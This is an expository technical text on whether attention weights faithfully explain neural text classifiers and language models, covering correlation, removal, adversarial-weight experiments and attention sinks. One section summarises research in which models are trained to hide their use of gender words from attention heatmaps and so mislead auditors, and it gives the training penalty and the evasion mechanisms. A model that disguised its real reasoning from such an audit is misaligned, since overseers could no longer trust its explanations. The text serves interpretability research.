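Recurrent text classifiers are in some ways an easy case for interpreting attention weights. Each text has one set of weights, so there is no need to choose among heads and layers, and no residual connection carries information around the attention layer. However, the recurrent encoder combines information from different words before the attention layer receives it.

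### Agreement with gradients and removal

One of the film reviews that Jain and Wallace used contains the phrase "what a waste of time". Their BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The heatmap highlighted "waste", a plausible explanation for the prediction, but the attention weights had a Kendall correlation of only 0.29 with the gradients. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

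Jain and Wallace made the same comparison on whole test sets, whose average text length ranged from 8 to more than 2,000 words. They also trained models with a simple averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about other words. The table gives the mean correlation with attention for some of their tasks. Where the table gives a range, it covers the different classes the model predicted.

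| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Inference between two sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

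Across the tasks, the mean correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. The BiLSTM's correlation with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

Mixing in the encoder can account for much of this gap. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, so the gradient of the summed score with respect to word $x_t$ is

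$$\sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging encoder, a word affects only its own hidden state, so only the term with $s = t$ remains and the gradient is $\alpha_t$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the word. This architecture therefore produces a sizeable correlation between attention weights and gradients, as did the one-layer transformer that Lopardo and colleagues analysed. In a BiLSTM, a word can affect every hidden state, so it can have a large gradient even if its own position has a small attention weight.

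The high correlations for the averaging encoder are therefore weak evidence that attention shows which tokens a model relies on. The low correlations for the BiLSTM are better evidence against that claim, especially since leave-one-out, which does not hold the attention weights fixed, gave similar results. The average correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder than for the BiLSTM.

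Jain and Wallace don't treat either measure as the truth about a model, and they admit that any threshold for a good enough correlation is subjective. Leave-one-out is the more relevant of the two when reliance is defined by removal. The BiLSTM's attention weights agreed with leave-one-out better than chance on average in every task, but only barely for hockey and baseball.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

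Jain and Wallace also tested whether the output depended on the particular attention weights. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The median change was 0.006 for the "waste" review and was also small for many other texts, including some in which one word had held most of the weight.

The formula for $\hat{y}$ suggests how this can happen. Suppose that the scores $s_t$ in a negative review all lie between −5.2 and −4.0 because the encoder has spread information about the negative sentiment across every position. The weighted sum then lies in the same range whatever the weights are, and the output lies between 0.005 and 0.018, so shuffling the weights can't change the output by more than about 0.013.

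The model in this example may still rely on "waste". If that word made all the scores negative, deleting it would change the output a lot. Shuffling therefore tests whether the output depends on how the model weights its hidden states, not whether the model relies on a word.

In their best-known experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while barely changing the output. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence and let the output move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. In the film review, they could shift the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and still get an output of 0.01. In many texts, the divergence came close to its maximum of 0.69. A high original weight on one word made such alternatives only slightly harder to find.

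Jain and Wallace concluded that the original heatmap was misleading, since "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. But they acknowledged that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights, and that a text might contain several sufficient reasons for the same label, with each heatmap showing one of them.

The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output substantially, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a few words in the notes indicate the disease with high precision. When the model predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same output, probably because a note about a patient without diabetes need not contain any particular word that indicates the disease is absent.

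### Removing the highest-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test for attention. They asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers above, whatever words those states represent. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the other weights so they summed to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the summed vector would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

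Serrano and Smith (2019) trained 24 classifiers to predict topic labels from Yahoo Answers and ratings from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, with five or ten classes per dataset. Half were hierarchical models, which apply attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. The other half applied a single attention layer to all the words. For each dataset, they trained each design once with a recurrent encoder, once with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only nearby words, and once with no encoder.

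In the hierarchical models, the experiment removed whole sentences. Serrano and Smith compared the effect of removing the sentence with the highest weight to that of removing a random other sentence. With recurrent encoders, the decisions changed as follows:

| Dataset | Only without the top sentence | Only without the random sentence | Without either one | In neither case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
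| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| IMDb | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 87.7% |

The sentence with the highest attention weight was clearly more important than a random one. But removing it left 86% to 91% of decisions unchanged, even though these documents had only 4 to 16 sentences on average. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport can each be enough to identify the topic.

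Attention weights were better at identifying single words. In the recurrent word-level model for IMDb, where reviews averaged 395 words, removing the hidden state with the highest weight changed 14.6% of decisions, compared with 0.2% for a random one. Part of the difference arises because removing a state with a large weight changes the weighted sum more than removing one with a tiny weight.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the order of the attention weights with three others: a random order, the order of the gradients of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and the order of each weight multiplied by its gradient. The attention order usually needed fewer removals than the random order. But in ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed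 fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

Because the output layer is linear, the gradient for a hidden state shows whether that state supports the predicted class or counts against it. Attention weights have no sign, so removing items in order of attention can also remove evidence against the decision, which makes the decision harder to change.

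In 14 of the 24 models, removing the single item with the highest attention weight changed more decisions than removing the one with the highest gradient. In the word-level IMDb model without an encoder, for instance, removing the item with the highest gradient changed 11.4% of decisions, compared with 27.9% for the highest weight and 36.8% for the highest product of weight and gradient. In all 24 models, removing the item with the highest product changed more decisions than removing the item with the highest weight, as the algebra of a weighted sum would suggest.

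In the hierarchical models without an encoder, removing the top sentence changed 21% to 41% of decisions, compared with 9% to 14% in those with a recurrent encoder. Without encoders, attention was generally as good as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith infer that a recurrent encoder spreads the information from a few words over many positions, which would also explain why they often had to remove a large part of a text before the decision changed.

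### A dispute about the word "explanation"

Later in 2019, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation experiments convincing but disputed the argument based on shuffled and adversarial weights.

One objection is that Jain and Wallace treated the weights as separate from the model. In a trained classifier, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and training adjusts this layer together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace disconnected the attention layer and searched for new weights separately for each text. They never produced a model that would compute those weights, so no user would see the resulting heatmaps.

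The search could also change the weights in many ways without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a two-class model's prediction depends on the weights only through the single number $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so fixing $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$ and the sum of the weights leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change. This is a more extreme form of the identifiability problem in transformer heads, where the weights typically have to match 64 numbers instead of one.

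Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining objection is that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They say that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation". Testing plausibility would require human judges, whom Jain and Wallace did not use. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that if an explanation has to be faithful, it is reasonable to ask whether a model could give the same predictions with very different weights. Whether a model relied on a word is a question of faithfulness, so the defence based on plausibility doesn't help to settle it.

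In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter set out three conditions for attention to be a faithful explanation: it should be necessary for good performance, hard to manipulate, and useful outside the model that produced it. They ran four tests of these conditions on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets.

### The four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention was necessary by training the same BiLSTM with all attention weights fixed and equal. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for a task on types of anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDb. It fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and by less than 0.01 on the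 two news datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that models trained with equal attention weights scored about as well as ordinary ones on the news datasets. They dropped these datasets, arguing that attention can't explain much if a model doesn't need it. One of them was the hockey and baseball task, which had the lowest correlations between attention weights and other measures of token importance in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Those low correlations are therefore weaker evidence against attention in general. But a model trained with equal weights can learn to compensate for them, so its good score doesn't prove that an ordinary model ignores its attention weights.

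For the second test, they trained eight models from different random starting points and measured how much the attention weights varied. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On diabetes notes that the model classified as negative, they varied a lot, so the large divergence that Jain and Wallace found there was less remarkable than it had seemed. However, if retraining can change a heatmap completely while the predictions stay almost the same, either the models rely on different words or the heatmaps are unreliable, and the weights alone aren't enough to tell which.

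The third test moved the attention weights into a simpler model that processes each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained this model with weights from four sources: equal weights, weights that it learned itself, the BiLSTM's weights, and weights from an adversarial BiLSTM that they had trained for the fourth test. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Equal weights | Own weights | BiLSTM's weights | Adversary's weights |
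|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple model performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with its own, so the BiLSTM's weights contain useful information about the words. The gain was large for diabetes and slight for SST. But a word can help predict the label even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it. The weights are also computed from hidden states that contain information about the whole text, so they may pass some of that context to the simple model, which otherwise has none.

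In the fourth test, they trained a complete adversarial model. Its loss for each text rewards predictions close to those of the original model and weights far from the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model and $\lambda$ controls how much the difference in attention weights counts. Unlike the search by Jain and Wallace, this method produces one set of parameters that has to work for all texts.

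On all four remaining datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversarial model whose attention weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average and whose F1 score was about as good. On the diabetes dataset, raising the divergence to 0.65 lowered the F1 score to 0.690. On IMDb, the score was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.62, and 0.888 when the divergence was almost at its maximum. On SST, they could increase the divergence with little effect on the score. They conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though much less so than the text-by-text search had suggested.

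The IMDb adversary had an F1 score of 0.905, but its attention weights lowered the simple model's score to 0.700. Wiegreffe and Pinter interpret the simple model's poor result as showing that adversarial weights are not as good as ordinary ones. The result also shows that a BiLSTM can classify reviews very well while its heatmap highlights words that are of little use for the task.

### Which of the original inferences survive

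Jain and Wallace were wrong to infer from adversarial weights that the original heatmap is worthless. They showed that the output layer gives nearly the same prediction with many sets of weights, but not that the trained attention layer could have produced those weights. Their suggestion that the alternatives are equally plausible explanations also fails on three of the four datasets, where the adversarial weights did much worse than the original ones in the simple model.

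Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the low correlations, so that finding stands. A weaker version of the argument about alternatives also holds, namely that for some tasks, two trained models can make nearly the same predictions with very different heatmaps. A reader who sees only a heatmap and a correct prediction therefore can't infer that the model needed the highlighted words. None of the four tests removes words from the input, so none measures reliance directly. The tests show that ordinary attention weights are informative about the task, but the weights could still be a poor guide to what a particular model used for a particular text.

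*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the dispute, describes later work that challenges even the part on which both sides agreed. Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME and several gradient-based methods and found little agreement among any of them. They concluded that agreement between methods should not be a test of an explanation. If so, a low correlation between attention and gradients could be evidence against the gradients. The comparison with leave-one-out is harder to dismiss, because leave-one-out directly measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed.

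### Models trained to hide a word

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, approached the problem from the side of someone who wants to mislead an auditor. They chose a set of words in advance, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and trained models to give these words little attention while still using them. To do so, they added a penalty to the training loss:

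$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of chosen words. If they receive half of the attention, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$, and if they receive 1%, it is $0.01\lambda$.

The chosen words mattered in all four tasks. In the first, models distinguished physicians from surgeons by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage models to use gender. In the second, the label was the gender of a person on Wikipedia, and the pronouns in the text determined it completely. The third paired each film review sentence with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the words to hide were all those in the review sentence. In the fourth, models predicted graduate admissions from reference letters that ended with the student's rank. The table gives the accuracy for some of the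 models, with the share of attention on the chosen words in brackets.

| Task and model | Words deleted or masked | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| Gender, word embeddings only | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (under 0.01%) |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 61.0% (0.07%) |
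| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4% | 90.8% (96.2%) | 90.2% (under 0.01%) |

For BERT, the share is the highest share of attention that any head gave from the classification token to the chosen words. Pruthi and colleagues also blocked attention in BERT between the chosen words and all other words, to stop the chosen words from passing information to the others.

The gender task is the most convincing, because a model can't reach 100% accuracy without the pronouns. In the task of telling physicians from surgeons, the chosen words add only about three points of accuracy, so most predictions may not depend on them. The penalty also did not always work. On the film reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell most of the way to chance, which Pruthi and colleagues tentatively attribute to the model's small size.

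They also investigated how the models got around the penalty. After training the BiLSTM for the gender task, they set its attention to the pronouns to exactly zero. It still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly, because the recurrent encoder had copied the pronouns' information to other positions. The same change reduced the accuracy of the model without an encoder to about 50%, because that model can use the pronouns only by attending to them directly. It had instead learned much longer embeddings for the pronouns, which made up for their small weights. A norm-based analysis like that of Kobayashi and colleagues should detect these longer vectors, but it would miss the BiLSTM's use of the pronouns, because the encoder copies their information elsewhere before attention is applied.

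This BiLSTM also shows a limit of Serrano and Smith's removal test. Zeroing the attention to the pronouns changes almost nothing, so the test would count their hidden states as unimportant, even though deleting the pronouns from the text would remove the only evidence that determines the label.

Three graduate students used attention heatmaps to judge whether gender had influenced predictions about physicians and surgeons. They thought it had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the penalized model, although using gender also improved that model's accuracy. They rated the penalized model's heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 for ordinary ones. Heatmaps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored 1.00, because they usually put nearly all the weight on one uninformative word. Three people are too few to estimate how often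 users would be fooled, but the difference between 66% and zero is hard to attribute to chance.

These experiments show that a model can rely on a word despite giving it a low attention weight, and that someone who controls the training can exploit this. They leave open whether ordinary training produces such models. In the gender task, the ordinary models correctly placed almost all their attention on the pronouns. Pruthi and colleagues conclude only that any insight from attention depends on knowing how the developer trained the model.

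### Differences between tasks

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their penalty on models that generate sequences, where it sometimes reduced performance more than it did in classifiers. Their English-to-German translation model scored 24.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. When the penalty reduced attention to the aligned source words from 20.6% to 1.1%, the score fell to 20.6. A model with equal attention weights scored 18.5, and one without attention scored 14.9. On artificial tasks such as reversing a sequence, the penalty did almost no harm.

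Bibal and colleagues report a broader 2019 comparison by Vashishth and colleagues. In tasks with a single input text, such as sentiment classification, Vashishth and colleagues found that attention acts much like a gate that scales each hidden state, and they argue that its weights don't explain the prediction. In tasks that relate two texts, such as translation or inference between sentences, they found that changing the learned weights significantly damages performance and that attention does appear to correlate with importance. This would mean that most of the early dispute concerned single-text tasks, where models depend least on attention.

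Jain and Wallace's own results fit this division only in part. Question answering also relates two texts, and Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights changed the predictions on CNN articles considerably. Yet the correlation between attention and leave-one-out on that dataset was only 0.16, among the lowest. The weights can therefore strongly affect the output and still be a poor ranking of the words. Inference between sentences fits better, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.44, but the correlation was about as high for the diabetes task, which uses a single text.

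The survey simplifies some of the experiments. It describes all of Pruthi and colleagues' datasets as gender-biased, although only two of their four classification tasks concern gender. It also reports that removing items ranked highly by attention changes decisions less often than removing items ranked highly by gradients. Serrano and Smith found this when they removed sets of items, but they found the opposite in most models when they removed only the top item.

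The most constructive results in the survey come from changing how the models are trained. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states different from one another, while Tutek and Šnajder trained recurrent models to keep each hidden state close to its own word. Both groups reported more faithful attention weights. Since the attention layer stayed the same, this supports the idea that the weights had been unfaithful largely because the encoder mixed information from different words. Transformers also mix this information, in every layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies language models that fail to avoid a forbidden word, still describes attention weights as a "routing signal" and not a direct indicator of information use.

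## Attention that collects on first tokens and separators

Many of the largest attention weights in a transformer fall on tokens with almost no content. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured where the 144 heads of BERT-base put their weight on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, the two separator tokens ([SEP]) in each segment received more than half of the attention, whereas an even spread would have given them about 1/64. Heads in early layers attended heavily to the classification token, and heads in late layers to periods and commas.

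Clark and colleagues suggested that the separator serves as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one head in layer 8, for example, direct objects give most of their weight to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly give it to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubted that a separator collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to use, because at the separators' own positions, the heads that attend heavily to separators gave more than 90% of their weight to separators and so gathered little from the words.

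They also computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small, which supports the no-op idea. However, this gradient treats each weight as if it could change alone, when any attention taken from the separator has to go to other tokens. The small gradients therefore show that the separator's value vector matters little, but they don't show what would happen if the separator were removed.

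The pattern seen in prose may not hold for source code. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, a 2022 paper, reports very low average attention to both special tokens when BERT processes code. The paper divides the attention by the number of times each token occurs, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Clark and colleagues.

### Sinks in language models

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" while looking for a way to run decoders efficiently on very long texts. One way to save memory is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. (A perplexity of 10 means that the next token was, on average,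 as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely options.) The effect varied between models. In a similar test, dropping the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that a standard 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average across layers, and 83% in layer 21. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% of the 5,120 in the 70B model and 78% of the 16,128 in the 405B model. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models.

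Sinks also occur elsewhere in a text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which don't have to generate text from left to right, sinks move around and often fall on mask tokens or white space.

### Where the spare weight goes

A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no position has anything useful for it. Suppose 999 text tokens follow the first token, and the value vectors are single numbers: 1 for every text token and 0 for the first. If all the scores are equal, the head outputs 0.999. To bring the output down to 0.05, the first token needs a weight of 0.95, which means that its score must exceed the others by

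$$\ln\left(999 \times \frac{0.95}{0.05}\right) = 9.85$$

The value vector at a sink typically has a small norm, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separators. The first position is a convenient place for a sink in a decoder because every later position can attend to it.

If the first token now disappears from memory, the softmax multiplies all the other weights by 20, and the output jumps from 0.05 to 1. The same rescaling made the first token matter in the earlier three-token example. Xiao and colleagues explain the collapse of Llama-2 in essentially the same way, saying that without the first tokens, the softmax loses most of its denominator and the remaining weights no longer resemble those in training.

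### Doing nothing and mixing less

Individual heads provide good evidence for the "do nothing" account. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds very little to the hidden state unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case it adds a lot.

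*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a similar head from earlier work on Llama 2 7B, which is active on code but gives nearly all its weight to the first token on ordinary prose. The paper also proves that a sink is unavoidable in one simple task, where the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. At an ordinary position, the output can be zero only if each text token has a tiny weight or a tiny value vector. The value vectors can't all be tiny, because the head uses them to compute the average at the trigger, so the weights on the text must be tiny and nearly all the weight must go to the start token.

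In a one-layer model this holds at every position without a trigger. In deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. The proof covers attention-only models, so it doesn't establish what sinks do in a full language model. Ran-Milo also showed that ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and skips normalization, can solve the same task with no weight on the start token. This supports the view that the sum-to-1 rule creates the sink.

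Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks serve a broader purpose, preventing over-mixing. After enough attention layers, the hidden states of different positions can become too similar to be useful. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares a similar effect in graph networks to stirring paint until all the colours merge into one. A head that gives most of its weight to a sink adds little to this mixing.

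To test whether sinks limit mixing between tokens, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further without the start token. But a model that has always had a start token may behave strangely without one for other reasons. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text with different context lengths, which avoids this problem. Sinks were almost absent with a context of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, while the models reached similar losses. This fits the account because longer contexts should cause more mixing, but longer contexts might also give heads more occasions to do nothing.

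The two accounts are compatible. If many heads do nothing at most positions, less mixing is the result.

### A circuit in GPT-2

Neither account explains how the weights get to the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Its heads add a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query, so the score before scaling has two parts:

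$$q_i \cdot k_j = (x_i W_q)\cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j$$

The second part doesn't depend on $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of position $j$ equally for every token that attends to it. It is unusually large for the first position in most of the deeper layers. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, and the feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large coordinates. The key matrices then map these coordinates to a direction close to that of the query bias.

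Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each step on 300 excerpts of 40 tokens from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. The table shows the average weight that tokens in the second half of each excerpt gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
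| Skip the feed-forward networks | 28.3% |
| Zero the key weights for three very large coordinates | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 56.1% |

The last row shows that the sink in GPT-2 doesn't depend on which word comes first. But the circuit can't explain every sink, because many models with strong sinks have no query bias. Different architectures seem to produce sinks through different mechanisms, which suggests that sinks are useful but doesn't show what they are useful for.

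### Two senses of relying on a token

Removing a sink can break the model even when the sink's content hardly matters. Llama-2-13B's perplexity on a book was 5.40 with the original first four tokens and 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks. It rose to 5,158 when they removed those positions from memory.

Deleting the first token from the text may not remove the sink, because the next token becomes the first and can take over that role. Barbero and colleagues trained one model without a fixed start token. Omitting the start token from its input left the sink equally strong and raised the loss from 2.69 to 2.70. In another model, which had the same start token at the beginning of every training sequence, omitting it eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

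"The model relies on this token" can therefore mean either that the output would change if the token were a different one, or that it would change if that position were removed from the softmax. Models often rely strongly on sinks in the second sense but little in the first. Someone who asks which words led to an answer normally means the first sense, but a high attention weight is compatible with either.

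The difference also affects experiments that rank tokens by attention and remove the top ones. Removing a top-ranked sink may cause a very large drop in performance even if the ranking hasn't identified any word that mattered. *Contribution Weights* therefore leaves sinks in place in its main removal tests.

### Whether a sink carries information

In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that if it is always the same start token, its hidden states are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain information about the input. But these constant states can still affect the output.

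*Contribution Weights* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30. This leaves the token in the softmax, so the other tokens don't receive its share of the weight. Perplexity still rose steadily as the vector shrank. The paper's explanation is that the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a similar direction, so many small weights on them add up to an unwanted contribution to the output, and the first token's value vector cancels some of it by pointing slightly the other way. In the example with 999 text tokens, changing the first token's value from 0 to −0.05 would reduce the output from 0.05 to 0.0025. Attention weights are still a poor guide to this effect, accounting for 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens.

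Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found similar effects in models that process video, audio and text. They removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and added up the changes in accuracy on two tests of audio-visual hallucination. The sum was +1.36% for a head with 76% of its weight on the sink and −3.91% for another with 78%. So putting most of its weight on the sink doesn't show that a head is dispensable. Suppressing the sink across the model reduced accuracy on one video benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value vector as a bias that the model adds to every token's output.

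Sinks can contain information about the input when they can attend to it. In image transformers, tokens can attend to any position, and Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*) found two kinds of sink there that look alike in a heatmap. One kind has a value vector less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting that vector to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it was disruptive, as the "do nothing" account predicts. The other kind has a value vector of normal length and adds nearly the same vector to many patches. Removing its contribution changed the final patch vectors. In language models, sinks at later positions can also attend to the text before them. *Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that tokens attending to the same later sink receive a common mark that persists into deeper layers.

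Zhu and colleagues also gave the first token information from the whole prompt in one layer, without retraining the model. In four models, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, and the sink became weaker. The gains are small, but they suggest that later tokens can use information placed in the first position. They don't show that an unmodified decoder stores anything about the prompt there.

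### Models with weaker sinks

Qiu and colleagues gave attention heads another way to output almost nothing. They multiply a head's output by a gate, computed from the hidden state $x_i$ of the position that receives it:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta)$$

Here $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, the share fell from 83% to 4%. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76.

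In a variant where all heads shared the same gate values, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention. When the gate could vary only between 0.5 and 1, so that it never closed, the first token received 45.1%, almost as much as without a gate. The sink nearly disappeared only when each head could shut off its own output. This strongly supports the "do nothing" account, though a closed gate also reduces mixing.

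Gating doesn't remove every sink. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that it eliminated the "do nothing" kind but increased the kind that adds a shared vector. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the reduction in sinks in models of about one million parameters, which may be too small. Another design adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so the weights can sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, and it still performed best with several initial tokens in memory.

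Large models already use gated attention. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has 24 layers of gated attention and 69 layers that keep a running state of fixed size. A heatmap of softmax weights can cover only the 24 gated attention layers.

The weights in a gated model look cleaner, but this alone doesn't make them better evidence of reliance. Consider two heads that process "John travelled to the garden", with the same value vectors for the words and a value vector of zero for the first token, a start marker:

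| Head | First token | "garden" | Other words | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | none |
| With a gate | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The two heads have the same output, because $0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ and $0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$. But in the second heatmap the head appears to draw heavily on "garden", while in the first it correctly appears nearly idle. A reader of a gated model's heatmap therefore also needs the gate values. If the gate has a different value for each coordinate, the reader can't correct the weights with a single multiplier and has to calculate the gated vectors. Qiu and colleagues evaluated their models by loss and benchmark scores, which don't show whether the weights predict the effect of removing a word.

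### Dropping the sink from a heatmap

A common remedy for sinks is to delete the first token or the separators from a heatmap and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This makes small differences between words visible. Within one head and one position, it doesn't change how the words rank by weight, because it multiplies all their weights by the same number.

Rescaling the weights without the sink removes the evidence that a head is idle. If the sink had 95% of the weight, rescaling multiplies the other weights by 20, which makes the first head in the table look like the second but without the second head's gate. The rescaled weights are also exactly those the head would produce if the model blocked attention to the sink, a kind of change that can make a language model fail.

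The problem gets worse when a researcher averages several heads. Suppose an idle head gives 0.95 to the first token, 0.04 to "travelled" and 0.01 to "garden", while an active head gives them 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The average weights are 0.07 for "travelled" and 0.405 for "garden". If the researcher drops the first token and rescales each head before averaging, the averages become 0.46 and 0.54, because the idle head now counts as much as the active one. Averaging first and then dropping the first token preserves the original ratio between the two words.

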